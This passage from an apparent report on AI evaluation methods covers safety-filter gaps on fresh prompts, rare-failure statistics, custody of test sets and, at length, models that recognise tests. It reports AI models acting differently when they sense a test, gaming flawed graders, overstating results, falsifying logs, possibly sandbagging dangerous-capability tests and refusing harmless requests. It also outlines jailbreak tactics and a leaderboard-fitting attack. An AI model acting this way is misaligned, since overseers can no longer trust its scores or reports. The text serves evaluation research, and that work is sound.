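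The shortage is worse for safety, because a single scale does not describe safe behaviour well and statistical models with several scales need more data. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that attempts to fit two or three scales to each of 15 small capability tests generally failed to converge on stable values. An auditor with a small panel may do better to equate one narrow test at a time than to model safety as a whole.

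Many models are also near-copies of one another. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied over 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and noted that many were modified or merged versions of a few original models. Counting these as independent makes results look more precise than they are, so an auditor can learn more from eight unrelated models than from dozens of variants of one. In the worked example, if the eight panel models were two near-identical versions of each of four models, the interval would widen from about 8 points either way to about 15, and a gap of 8 points would be well within the margin of error.

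More detailed records would help to find suitable models. Mean and linear equating need only total scores, but the Rasch model and checks for family bias need each model's result on each question, which developers rarely publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing such results should be standard practice. Its repository, OpenEval, holds over 10.7 million answers from 444 models, although the number of models per test ranges from 11 to 252. The paper also proposes releasing the questions, which would spoil an audit form for later use. Equating needs only an ID number for each question and a record of which models passed it, so an auditor could publish those and keep the wording private.

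### Old panels and hard tests

A panel of old models may be too weak to calibrate a test for current models. If every panel model fails nearly all the tasks on two hacking tests, the auditor can't tell from their scores which test is harder. The auditor would have to extend the conversion line far beyond the data, and METR's two versions show how misleading that can be.

Ranges go out of date quickly. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, uses questions chosen so that the models available on 24 August 2026 would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October, only 29 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard fell within that range, and 22 were above it, with the best at 91.6%. The questions still separated strong models from weak ones, and their relative difficulty need not have changed. But a panel fixed in August would have contained few or no models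 comparable to the new leaders.

Refusal tests are less prone to this problem, because an old model can still refuse nearly everything. But a weak model may fail to understand a long or cleverly disguised request and give a harmless answer that the scoring rule counts as safe. The panel's results would then make the request look easier to refuse than it is for a model that understands it.

Adding newer models to the panel solves the problem of range but can bring back contamination. Once the official questions are public, any later model may have trained on them, so a panel that is certain to be clean can be no more capable than the best models available when the questions came out. An auditor can use more capable models only if their training data is open to inspection or the official form has stayed private. The auditor could also extend the scale through a chain of overlapping panels and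 test forms, but each link adds error. If each link added an independent error of 1.2 points, as in the worked example, four links would make the conversion uncertain by 2.4 points before the audited model had answered any questions.

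## Safety tests, 2024 to 2026: what happens on fresh prompts

Before auditors can equate two safety tests, they need some idea of what makes two prompts equally hard. GSM1k could match problems by the number of steps and the size of the answer. Safety tests have no comparable measure of difficulty, and they don't all score the same thing.

A refusal test counts how many harmful requests a model declines. A filter test measures the accuracy of a *safety filter*, a separate model that checks requests before they reach the chatbot, so it also includes harmless requests that the filter should let through. In a staged scenario, the model plays a role, such as an assistant with access to a company's email, and testers record whether it breaks a rule to finish its task.

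People often disagree about which answers are safe. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety tests. One needed several training sessions and rounds of labelling because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful.

Test makers write rules for scoring answers, but a model can learn those rules. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test from the non-profit MLCommons in which medical advice generally passes if the answer includes a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is correct. A model trained to add disclaimers would pass on both old and new prompts, so an audit that used the same rule would find no gap between the two scores.

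Harmful requests also vary in subtlety. One person may ask outright for a program that steals passwords, while another claims to need it for a security course. Both requests fit the description "asks for help with cybercrime", but a model may refuse only the first. Ghosh and colleagues report a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval automatically rewrote prompts to get past a model's defences. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. An auditor who writes slightly subtler prompts than the official ones could therefore find a large gap even if the developer had not inflated the score.

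### Ten safety filters and 145 new prompts

This problem affects *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025), in which Young tested ten publicly available filters on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 written for the study. The table covers the nine filters for which Young lists both scores.

| Filter | Public prompts | New prompts | Audit gap | Gap on harmful prompts alone |
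|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | +57.2 | +53 to +62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | +45.6 | +39 to +48 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | +40.6 | +22 to +31 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | +38.6 | +18 to +27 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | +37.9 | +31 to +40 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | +27.8 | 0 to +9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | +26.2 | −6 to +3 |
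| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | +9.9 | +3 to +12 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | +6.5 | −4 to +5 |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate filter overall, but it had the largest gap, 57.2 points. The margin of error for 145 prompts is about 8 points, so chance can't explain the gap. Young suggests that the filters overfitted to the public collections or were trained on them, but acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination.

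Part of the gap comes from the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B let 97% of harmless prompts through but blocked only 22% of harmful ones, so it was bound to score worse on a set with few harmless prompts. The last column of the table removes this effect by comparing only harmful prompts, using totals from the paper. It gives ranges because the paper doesn't report how each filter handled the ten harmless new prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap shrinks from 26 points to at most 3, but Qwen3Guard's is still above 50.

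The new prompts were also subtler. One public prompt is a request for a script that hijacks someone's computer to mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, the writer claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get access to the vendor database. Young's examples of new attacks also include a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. A filter could reasonably let that question through. Across all ten filters, 96.8% of decisions on the new business-themed attacks were wrong.

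Difficulty also varied widely among the public prompts. Error rates were 9% to 28% for the harmful categories of JailbreakBench, but about 55% for the other two collections of attacks. Novelty can't explain this difference, because all of these prompts were public.

Qwen3Guard's gap may come more specifically from the different tactics used in the public and new prompts. Of the 800 harmful public prompts, 700 came from collections of jailbreaks, which use tricks such as asking the chatbot to play a character without rules. The new prompts relied more on plausible business or research settings. A filter that had learned to recognise the usual tricks would do well on the public prompts and badly on the new ones, even if it had never seen any of the public prompts. The gap would then reflect a real weakness in the filter rather than contamination.

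An auditor could separate these explanations by testing old and new requests both on their own and inside a business story. If the filter fails whenever there is a story, the problem is subtlety. If it blocks the old plain requests but misses equally blunt new ones, it has probably overfitted. Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 875 plain harmful requests and 397 jailbreak techniques, which would suit this design.

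Judging filters mainly by how small their gap is, as Young recommends, could reward poor filters. A filter that decided by coin toss would score about 50% on both the public and new sets, with almost no gap. One that blocked everything would score 62% on the public set and 93% on the new one, and its gap of −31 points would rank it first. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which had the smallest gap in the study, misclassified about a third of harmless prompts and about half of harmful ones. Buyers should also look at accuracy on new prompts, separately for harmful and harmless ones.

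### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

MLCommons avoids most of these problems by drawing two sets at random from one pool. Its AILuminate benchmark has 12,000 practice prompts, which developers can use to improve their models, and 12,000 official prompts, which MLCommons keeps secret. Each set has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 kinds of hazard. Half of the prompts ask directly for something harmful, and the rest come from a user who knows a little about getting round safeguards. As in a Kaggle competition, the random split means neither set should be systematically harder.

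The practice and official sets are large enough to reveal even a small gap. If a model gave unsafe answers to 1% of practice prompts, a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point on the official set would be more than chance usually produces. A clean comparison would require the same automatic scoring for both sets. Of the two practice tests MLCommons offers, only the online one allows this, because it uses the official test's private scoring system. The offline one uses openly available scoring models.

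Outsiders can't make that comparison, because MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing practice results. Ghosh and colleagues' paper omits results for individual systems. MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a guide to the test, describes the online practice test as a very close approximation to the official one but doesn't give paired scores. The ban on publishing practice results sensibly stops companies from advertising scores on prompts they have practised with. MLCommons could keep the ban for companies and still publish the average gap between practice and official scores itself.

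Ghosh and colleagues write that MLCommons has published a tenth of the practice set, but the guide describes the public sample as a tenth of the official test. If the guide were right, developers could have trained on 1,200 official prompts. The paper seems more likely to be right, because both documents call the official set confidential.

Even if the official set stays secret, a random split has two weaknesses as an audit. The companies that wrote the prompts could produce several variants of one idea, and those variants may have been split between the two sets. A model trained on the practice prompts would then have an advantage on their variants in the official set. The two sets also share a style and scoring rules, like the parallel forms in the 1991 school study, so coaching for that style would raise both scores.

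MLCommons tries to prevent this with rules. Developers may not tune a system to refuse the test's topics selectively, and the system they advertise must have the same safeguards as the one tested. Breaking these rules can lead to a permanent ban. MLCommons also keeps prompts in reserve that it can rotate into the official test to look for overfitting.

### Testing whether safety training carries over

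A developer can check for narrow training more directly than an outside auditor because it still has the model from before the training. It sets some scenarios aside, trains the model on the rest, and then tests both versions on all of them. Comparing the score changes on the two sets of scenarios cancels out most of any difference in their difficulty, as with the state and NAEP trends.

Suppose a company trains a model not to hide its mistakes from users. The table shows invented rates of bad behaviour.

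| Scenarios | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the training | 40% | 2% | 95% |
| New, but of the same kind | 38% | 6% | 84% |
| A different kind | 30% | 20% | 33% |

The company could truthfully report a 95% reduction on its own test. Most of this improvement carries over to new scenarios (second row), so it isn't just memory of particular ones. But in unfamiliar situations the model still hides its mistakes two-thirds as often as before. The third row is the most relevant to a release decision, because users will put the model in situations nobody staged. For a developer that has trained on AILuminate's practice set, the official prompts correspond roughly to the second row.

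The held-out set should also include harmless tasks, to catch a model that refuses more of everything. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested over 120 models and warned that a model can score 99.3 for safety while refusing a third of harmless requests.

They also found that safe behaviour depended on the kind of risk, which fits the idea that safety training teaches narrow habits. But they compared finished models from many developers, so they couldn't control what each model had trained on. A before-and-after experiment would provide much stronger evidence.

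Training can also damage something the developer isn't checking. Deniz and colleagues attribute one such loss to distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers. Among models with the same base architecture, the score for coping with misleading changes to a text fell from 56.9 to 2.6 when distillation lacked a step that corrects the model on its own answers. Much of the models' apparent ability survived, so an ordinary capability test could have missed the damage.

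### How many prompts can exclude a rare failure

Many of the failures that matter most are rare, and a clean result on a short test says little about them. If a model fails on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that it passes $n$ independent prompts without a single failure is $(1-p)^n$. To exclude a failure rate of $p$ with 95% confidence, the tester needs

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

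Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that excluding a failure rate of 1% takes 299 prompts without a failure. Excluding a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995, and 0.01% takes almost 30,000. If there is a single failure, excluding a 1% rate takes 473 prompts.

The prompts must also be independent, because a tester who rewords one request 299 times learns mostly about that request. The result applies only to prompts like those in the test, so 299 blunt requests can't rule out a 1% failure rate on subtle ones.

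Telling a low failure rate from an even lower one takes more prompts. Kaur considers a model that fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time. Shifting the odds tenfold towards the lower rate takes 458 prompts without a failure. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, going without a failure on 520 prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench test, is only weak evidence for the lower one. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance.

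An audit faces the same difficulty when both scores are very good. Suppose a model has no failures on 300 official prompts and three on 300 new ones. If the true failure rates were the same, each failure would be equally likely to occur on either test. The chance of all three landing on one test is about one in four, so this result is no evidence of inflation. With six failures, all on the new test, the chance falls to about 3%. These chances barely depend on the length of the tests, as long as both are equally long and failures are rare. Longer tests help because they produce more failures to compare.

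The table shows roughly how many prompts an auditor needs in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the score, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

| True official score | True score on new prompts | Prompts needed per test |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 85% | 110 |
| 99.5% | 99% | 4,700 |
| 99.95% | 99.9% | 47,000 |

The failure rate doubles in each of the last two rows, which could matter a great deal if the failures are dangerous. But few safety tests have thousands of prompts, let alone tens of thousands. Yu and colleagues found that developers of safety tests also typically report a single figure without a margin of error. Without one, readers can't tell whether a difference is due to chance.

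AILuminate is unusually large, but even its results are imprecise at the top of its scale. It grades a system "Excellent" if the system gives unsafe answers to at most 0.1% of prompts, which is 12 out of 12,000. A system that just qualifies could have a true rate of unsafe answers of about 0.16%. The automatic scoring adds uncertainty. MLCommons designed it to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. If it flagged one safe answer in 1,000, a perfectly safe system would have about an even chance of an "Excellent" grade.

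### When the favourable score is the low one

Several of these problems work in the opposite direction in tests of dangerous capabilities. Contamination makes the model look more dangerous, so a developer who wants a favourable result has no reason to train on the questions. The greater risk is under-elicitation, when weak testing understates the model's skill.

An auditor should therefore do more than repeat the developer's procedure on new tasks, because a weak procedure would produce a low score both times. Take the model from the first section that solved 20% of hacking tasks on the official test and 35% on the audit test, a gap of +15 points. The auditor used new tasks and also gave the model better tools and more time. To find out which made the difference, the auditor can run all four combinations, with invented results here:

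| | Developer's set-up | Auditor's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Official tasks | 20% | 33% |
| New tasks | 22% | 35% |

The better set-up accounts for 13 of the 15 points and the new tasks for only 2. The official tasks were a fair sample, but the developer had not drawn out the model's full ability. This doesn't show that the developer held back on purpose, since the auditor may have been more skilled or had a larger budget.

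A developer who allows one attempt per task and an auditor who allows ten can report very different scores for the same model. A model that solves a task on 5% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 40% of the time. The auditor's figure is more relevant if a real attacker could keep trying and would know when an attempt had worked. Refusals also matter, because a model that declines a hacking task may still be able to do it. The auditor may therefore need a version of the model without its usual safeguards.

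Failing to find a dangerous ability is stronger evidence of its absence when the search was more thorough. Kaur makes a similar point about *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Suppose a team succeeds against 90% of high-risk models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a particular model, the odds that the model is high-risk fall ninefold. That is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean answers on an ordinary test meant to distinguish failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the team succeeded against only 20% of high-risk models, and still 10% of acceptable ones, its failure would reduce the odds by 11%.

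The same reasoning applies to capability tests, so an auditor needs to know how often the testers' methods detect an ability that a model is known to have. The auditor can check this by giving the testers a model with a known skill, without telling them about the skill, and seeing whether they find it.

A low audit score also doesn't invalidate a high official score for a dangerous ability. If the model completed a dangerous task during the official test without having seen the solution, it can do that task even if an auditor fails to reproduce the result. It is reasonable to average refusal rates from two fair tests of the same kind, but for a dangerous ability the better-elicited result should count for more, and that will often be the higher one.

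## Models that recognise tests, 2025 to 2026: when a fresh test shows no gap

Testing a model on new questions can reveal that its developer prepared it for the old ones. This is much less useful if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, because it may recognise the new questions as a test too. Volkswagen's cars passed repeated laboratory emissions tests because their software detected test conditions and reduced emissions in response.

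The size of the problem depends on how often the model recognises a test and on how much its behaviour then changes. Suppose a model scores $s_T$ on prompts it takes to be part of a test and $s_U$ on prompts it takes to be ordinary use. It recognises the official test on a share $r_O$ of prompts and the audit test on a share $r_A$. If the two tests are otherwise equivalent, the audit gap is

$$G = d\,(r_O - r_A)(s_T - s_U)$$

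The gap is zero when $r_O = r_A$, even if $s_T$ and $s_U$ are far apart. In the hypothetical example below, a model refuses 96% of the harmful requests it takes to be tests and 80% of the rest.

| | Share of prompts the model takes to be a test | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Official test | 90% | 94.4% |
| Fresh test | 90% | 94.4% |
| Real use | 10% | 81.6% |

The official score overstates refusals in real use by 12.8 points, but an auditor who compared only the two tests would see no sign of it.

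### How often models notice

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often it mentions a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that during part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, the share of runs with remarks about being in a safety test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI explained that this stage trained the model's abilities and came before any safety training. The model had not practised on safety scenarios, so it seems to have learned to make such remarks from other tasks. The article also cites Needham and colleagues (2025) for the view that models become more aware of their situation as they become more capable.

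Newer models fit that view. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which found that the model showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

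These counts need a comparison with real use, because a model that suspected a test everywhere would not be recognising tests. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen made such a comparison for OpenAI, running six models on a test of whether a model respects warnings and comparing the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. The models could therefore distinguish tests from real use fairly well, though they also raised many false alarms.

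In an earlier sample of internal Codex traffic, OpenAI had confirmed that a model was reasoning about grading or oversight in only about 0.01% of conversations. The two results are hard to compare because Hsu and Arnesen picked situations that resembled a safety test, while the earlier sample was ordinary work and OpenAI counted only cases that a person had checked.

Counting a model's remarks about being tested has other weaknesses. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of these remarks than Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and their wording, according to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepts that its models may notice tests more consistently than its researchers can measure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps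 in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### What changes when a model notices

During the training stage in which o3's remarks about tests increased tenfold, its behaviour in safety scenarios did not generally improve. In one scenario, where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its earlier answers, the rate of misaligned actions (ones its developers did not intend) fluctuated but ended close to where it began. In many other scenarios, the rate rose or stayed high. However, OpenAI and Apollo had found that such remarks affected the behaviour of the finished o3, so this result may not hold for later stages of training.

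Those later stages are hard to interpret. In a scenario about falsifying a log, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% by the time of release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its other reasons. In another scenario, where a high score would stop the model's release, the same kind of reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

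Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, which is the opposite of what people usually fear. With the test as the official result and real use as the audit, every gap is negative.

Wrong guesses about the test's purpose may explain this. The model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings. It succeeded only 22.8% of the time when it inferred that the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because it treated the warning as one of those instructions. However, the researchers did not assign these guesses at random, so the warnings may have been clearer in the runs where the model guessed correctly.

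A better experiment keeps the task the same and changes what the model is told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
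| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model's rate fell by 27 points, while the older model's hardly changed. The effect on Fable 5.2 could be larger, since it may already have suspected a test in some runs without the line. But the experiment took only a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The line also told the models about the test, which is different from the models noticing it themselves.

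Another of peralice's results is more worrying because it suggests that these traps can distort comparisons between models. On a collection of them, Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But when peralice tried an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have flaws, Fable 5.2 exploited them. Peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak grading and overstates its results about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If that is right, the traps showed a threefold difference between two models that are about equally honest. A fresh set of similar traps would probably have given the same misleading result.

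### Tests drawn from real use

One response is to make the test harder to distinguish from real work. The UK's AI Security Institute built scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no sabotage of safety research by any of four models. The scenarios seemed less test-like than those of a standard auditing tool in 74% of comparisons, but they may still be recognisable as tests.

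OpenAI's *deployment simulation* method instead uses real conversations that users had with an earlier model. Researchers remove identifying details and let the new model continue from the same point. If the task involves tools, such as running code, a second language model imitates the tools' responses using a saved copy of the files and records of the original session.

Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks* reports that GPT-5.2 recognised older tests as tests with a probability of 99.72%, and that the new method lowered this sharply. OpenAI also compared the simulation's forecasts with what happened after release. It reported high accuracy for most risks, with only one forecast wrong by a factor of ten or more. This is encouraging, but a forecast that was wrong by a factor of five would not be counted as a miss under that threshold.

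The method can also find problems before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that in simulations of OpenAI employees' coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 task in 400. At that rate, a tester needs about 1,200 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such action. Developers have that many real tasks to draw on, but few outsiders do.

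Users' conversations may contain private or commercially sensitive material, and some could identify people even after a company has removed their names. A company therefore has good reason not to give the conversations to an outside auditor. But if it keeps them, it runs the audit itself despite having an interest in the result, as European carmakers did with their own laboratory tests.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) warns that inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses can reveal that a task is artificial, even when it began as real work. An environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. The starting point is also a problem because the earlier model wrote its side of the conversation, and the new model might have led the conversation in a different direction.

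Difficulty can also differ between the test and real use. Suppose a model respects 90% of clear warnings and 50% of unclear ones, whether or not it suspects a test. If 80% of the warnings in the test are unclear, it scores 58%. If only 20% are unclear in real use, it respects 82% of warnings there. The gap of −24 points is within the range that Hsu and Arnesen reported, even though test recognition played no part in it. They tried to match the two sets of cases but acknowledge that the match was approximate.

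A reference panel of older models that rarely recognise tests could help here too. If those models show the same 24-point gap, it probably comes from a difference in difficulty between the two sets. If they score about the same on both sets, test recognition becomes a more likely explanation for the newer model's gap.

### Monitoring after release

A developer can also watch what the model does once people are using it. This measures real use directly, as the fuel meters in European cars do.

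Monitoring has found failures that tests missed. In July 2026, OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks after incidents that its earlier tests had not predicted. It turned the incidents into new tests and reported that improving the model's results on them also led to safer behaviour in production. Auditors look for this kind of carry-over, though the evidence here comes from the developer itself.

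Monitoring a model in use finds a failure only after it has happened to somebody. Limiting this to internal use reduces the harm, but a company's researchers don't use a model the way the public does. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, and changes in users and tasks make it hard to compare one model with the next. Safeguards that block bad actions also hide what the model would have done without them.

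Monitoring also takes a lot of compute. OpenAI reported a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all external use in which GPT-6 Astra could operate tools. It also found this model harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a lack of recorded failures is weaker evidence than it would be if the monitor caught everything. A model could also behave well because it expects to be monitored, in which case its behaviour in monitored use would not predict its behaviour in unmonitored use.

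### Changing the model's internal representation

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can use the same questions twice and change the model instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers look for a direction in these numbers that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, then shift the model along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \lambda v$$

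Here $h$ is the list of numbers at one layer, $v$ is the direction and $\lambda$ sets the size and sign of the shift. Shifting $h$ this way is called *activation steering*. If $v$ points towards "this is a test", a negative $\lambda$ should make the model less likely to treat the prompt as a test. The questions don't change, so their difficulty can't explain any difference between the two scores.

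When Anthropic suppressed representations linked to test awareness in Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases. Transformer reports that test awareness explained part, but not all, of the model's improvement over its predecessors. The official score was therefore too favourable, but the model had probably improved too.

Anthropic repeated the check on a later model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6. It reported "moderate increases in misaligned behavior" when it suppressed one direction, according to a passage of its report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Suppressing other directions, including random ones, had much smaller effects. The random directions serve as a control, because any shift might damage a model and make it behave worse. With the suppression, the model misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but less than Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had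 not altered those three models, so the comparison doesn't show how all four would rank if none of them recognised the test.

Activation steering can miss a real effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers built to add a marker to its output in tests. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency to nearly zero on every dataset, but steering was less effective. An ordinary model may therefore still be sensitive to tests even if steering has no effect on it. Telling a model that it isn't being tested is easier than steering, but might not work on a model that is less likely to treat the statement as true.

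*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that steering models towards the test direction made them mention tests more often, but how much more depended on the model, and strong steering could damage performance generally. An auditor would have to find the right layer and strength for each model, and would need a level of access that companies may not give to outsiders.

It is also unclear what the directions represent. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered the open model GPT-OSS-20b towards sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. This raised its test awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming did. A model that acts differently in tests may therefore be trying to please the tester rather than to deceive anyone. Knowing which would help predict what the model will do next, but either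 way its test score is a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Are safety scores already misleading?

The critic thezvi argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so a new model that only matches its predecessor's safety scores is probably less safe. *OpenAI’s Astra alignment claims are dubious* disputes OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as its "most aligned model", partly because the main evidence was a trap inside a hacking test. A low rate of misbehaviour can't settle this dispute, because a well-behaved model and one that recognised the trap would both produce it.

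OpenAI acknowledges that models recognising tests can bias scores in either direction but still finds the tests useful. Models that did better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. This supports using the test to compare models, at least for that behaviour, although peralice's results suggest that rankings can be wrong too.

The evidence gives much less support to a release rule based on the score itself. The difference between test and real use varied by 27 points among the six models, so no single correction would fix all their scores. Imperfect matching may explain some of that variation. Even so, a developer who set a 95% threshold on such a test would not know what rate to expect from the released model. The critics' concern about absolute scores therefore seems justified, but the evidence doesn't support assuming that every model is less safe than its test score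 suggests.

The dispute is harder to resolve for dangerous capabilities, where a model that underperforms looks safer. OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and underperformed on them. The two groups may just as well have tested different skills, or one may have been better at drawing them out. Repeating OpenAI's tests while suppressing the model's representation of being tested would give some evidence about whether recognition affected the results.

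## Who holds the test questions, 2015 to 2026: custody, secrecy and rotation

A test stays fresh only while its questions are secret. Whoever has *custody* of a test set controls who may see, store, run and release it, and can let the questions leak at any stage.

| Stage | How the questions leak | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Authors keep copies, or draft questions with a company's chatbot | Confidentiality agreements, no outside AI tools |
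| Storage | Someone copies the file, or posts it where a web crawler finds it | Few people with access, and a log of who opened it |
| Running | The developer's servers receive every question | Run the model elsewhere, or forbid the developer to keep the questions |
| Reporting | Scores show the developer which changes helped | Few attempts and coarse results |
| Retirement | The tester goes on using a set that has leaked | A limit on use, fixed in advance |
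| Publication | Later models train on the questions | Publish only once a replacement is ready |

### Testing on the developer's own servers

Leaks are hardest to stop at the running stage. Most leading models run only on computers that their developers control, so an outside tester has to send the developer the questions. Many developers let customers turn off prompt storage. But *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that the tester must still trust the developer not to change this policy, and trust everyone who handles the data to follow it without error.

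In 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days with its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even for customers whose contracts had ruled out any storage, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, therefore declined to run its hidden questions on Claude Fable 5. A tester can't see what happens to the stored questions, though storing them doesn't mean training on them.

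The tester can avoid this by running the model on its own machines. In the ARC-AGI-2 competition, entries run for at most 12 hours on four graphics processors without internet access, so the questions stay on those machines (*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, 2026). However, four processors can't run the largest models, and a company may refuse to hand over a model worth billions. The developer wants to protect the model as much as the tester wants to protect the questions, so one of them usually has to give way.

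If the questions must go to the developer, a contract can at least limit how the developer uses them. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for AI agents that operate a computer screen, has unusually clear terms. The company running the model may use the private questions only for the evaluation. It may not train on them, search them for data or have staff read them, and it may keep only the temporary logs it needs to operate. The testers fix the version of the questions, prompts and scoring rules beforehand, and record the model's name, the time, the number of retries and the reasons for any failures. These measures can't prevent a breach, but they would help a reviewer check whether the test ran as agreed.

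### Fitting a hidden test without seeing it

Scores leak information too, even if nobody sees the questions. Suppose a tester holds 1,000 hidden requests, half of them harmful, and reports exactly how many a safety filter classifies correctly. A developer builds 200 useless filters, each of which classifies requests by a random but fixed rule and so should get about 50% right. The developer keeps the hundred or so that scored at least 50% and combines them into one filter that follows their majority vote.

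The filters it kept are right about 51.3% of the time on these particular requests, purely by luck. If $\delta$ is this small advantage and $m$ the number of filters, the majority is right on a share of roughly

$$\Phi\left(2\delta\sqrt{m}\right) = \Phi\left(2 \times 0.0126 \times \sqrt{100}\right) \approx 0.60$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The combined filter scores 60% on the hidden requests and still only 50% on any others, so the developer has inflated its score by 10 points without seeing a single question.

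Blum and Hardt (2015) describe this attack in *The Ladder*. They simulated it on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers, and the reported score quickly became far too favourable. Real developers don't submit random guesses, and the Kaggle competitions showed little overfitting. But those competitors were mostly trying to build good classifiers, and a company that only needs to pass has more reason to exploit the feedback.

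Rounding the scores helps less than one might expect. If the tester rounded to the nearest 5 points, about a dozen of the 200 filters would score 55%, and a majority vote of those would still get about 58% right.

Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so small lucky differences stay hidden. With $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden questions, and leaving out constant factors, the two kinds of leaderboard compare as follows:

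$$\text{exact scores: error can reach } \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{Ladder: error at most } \left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

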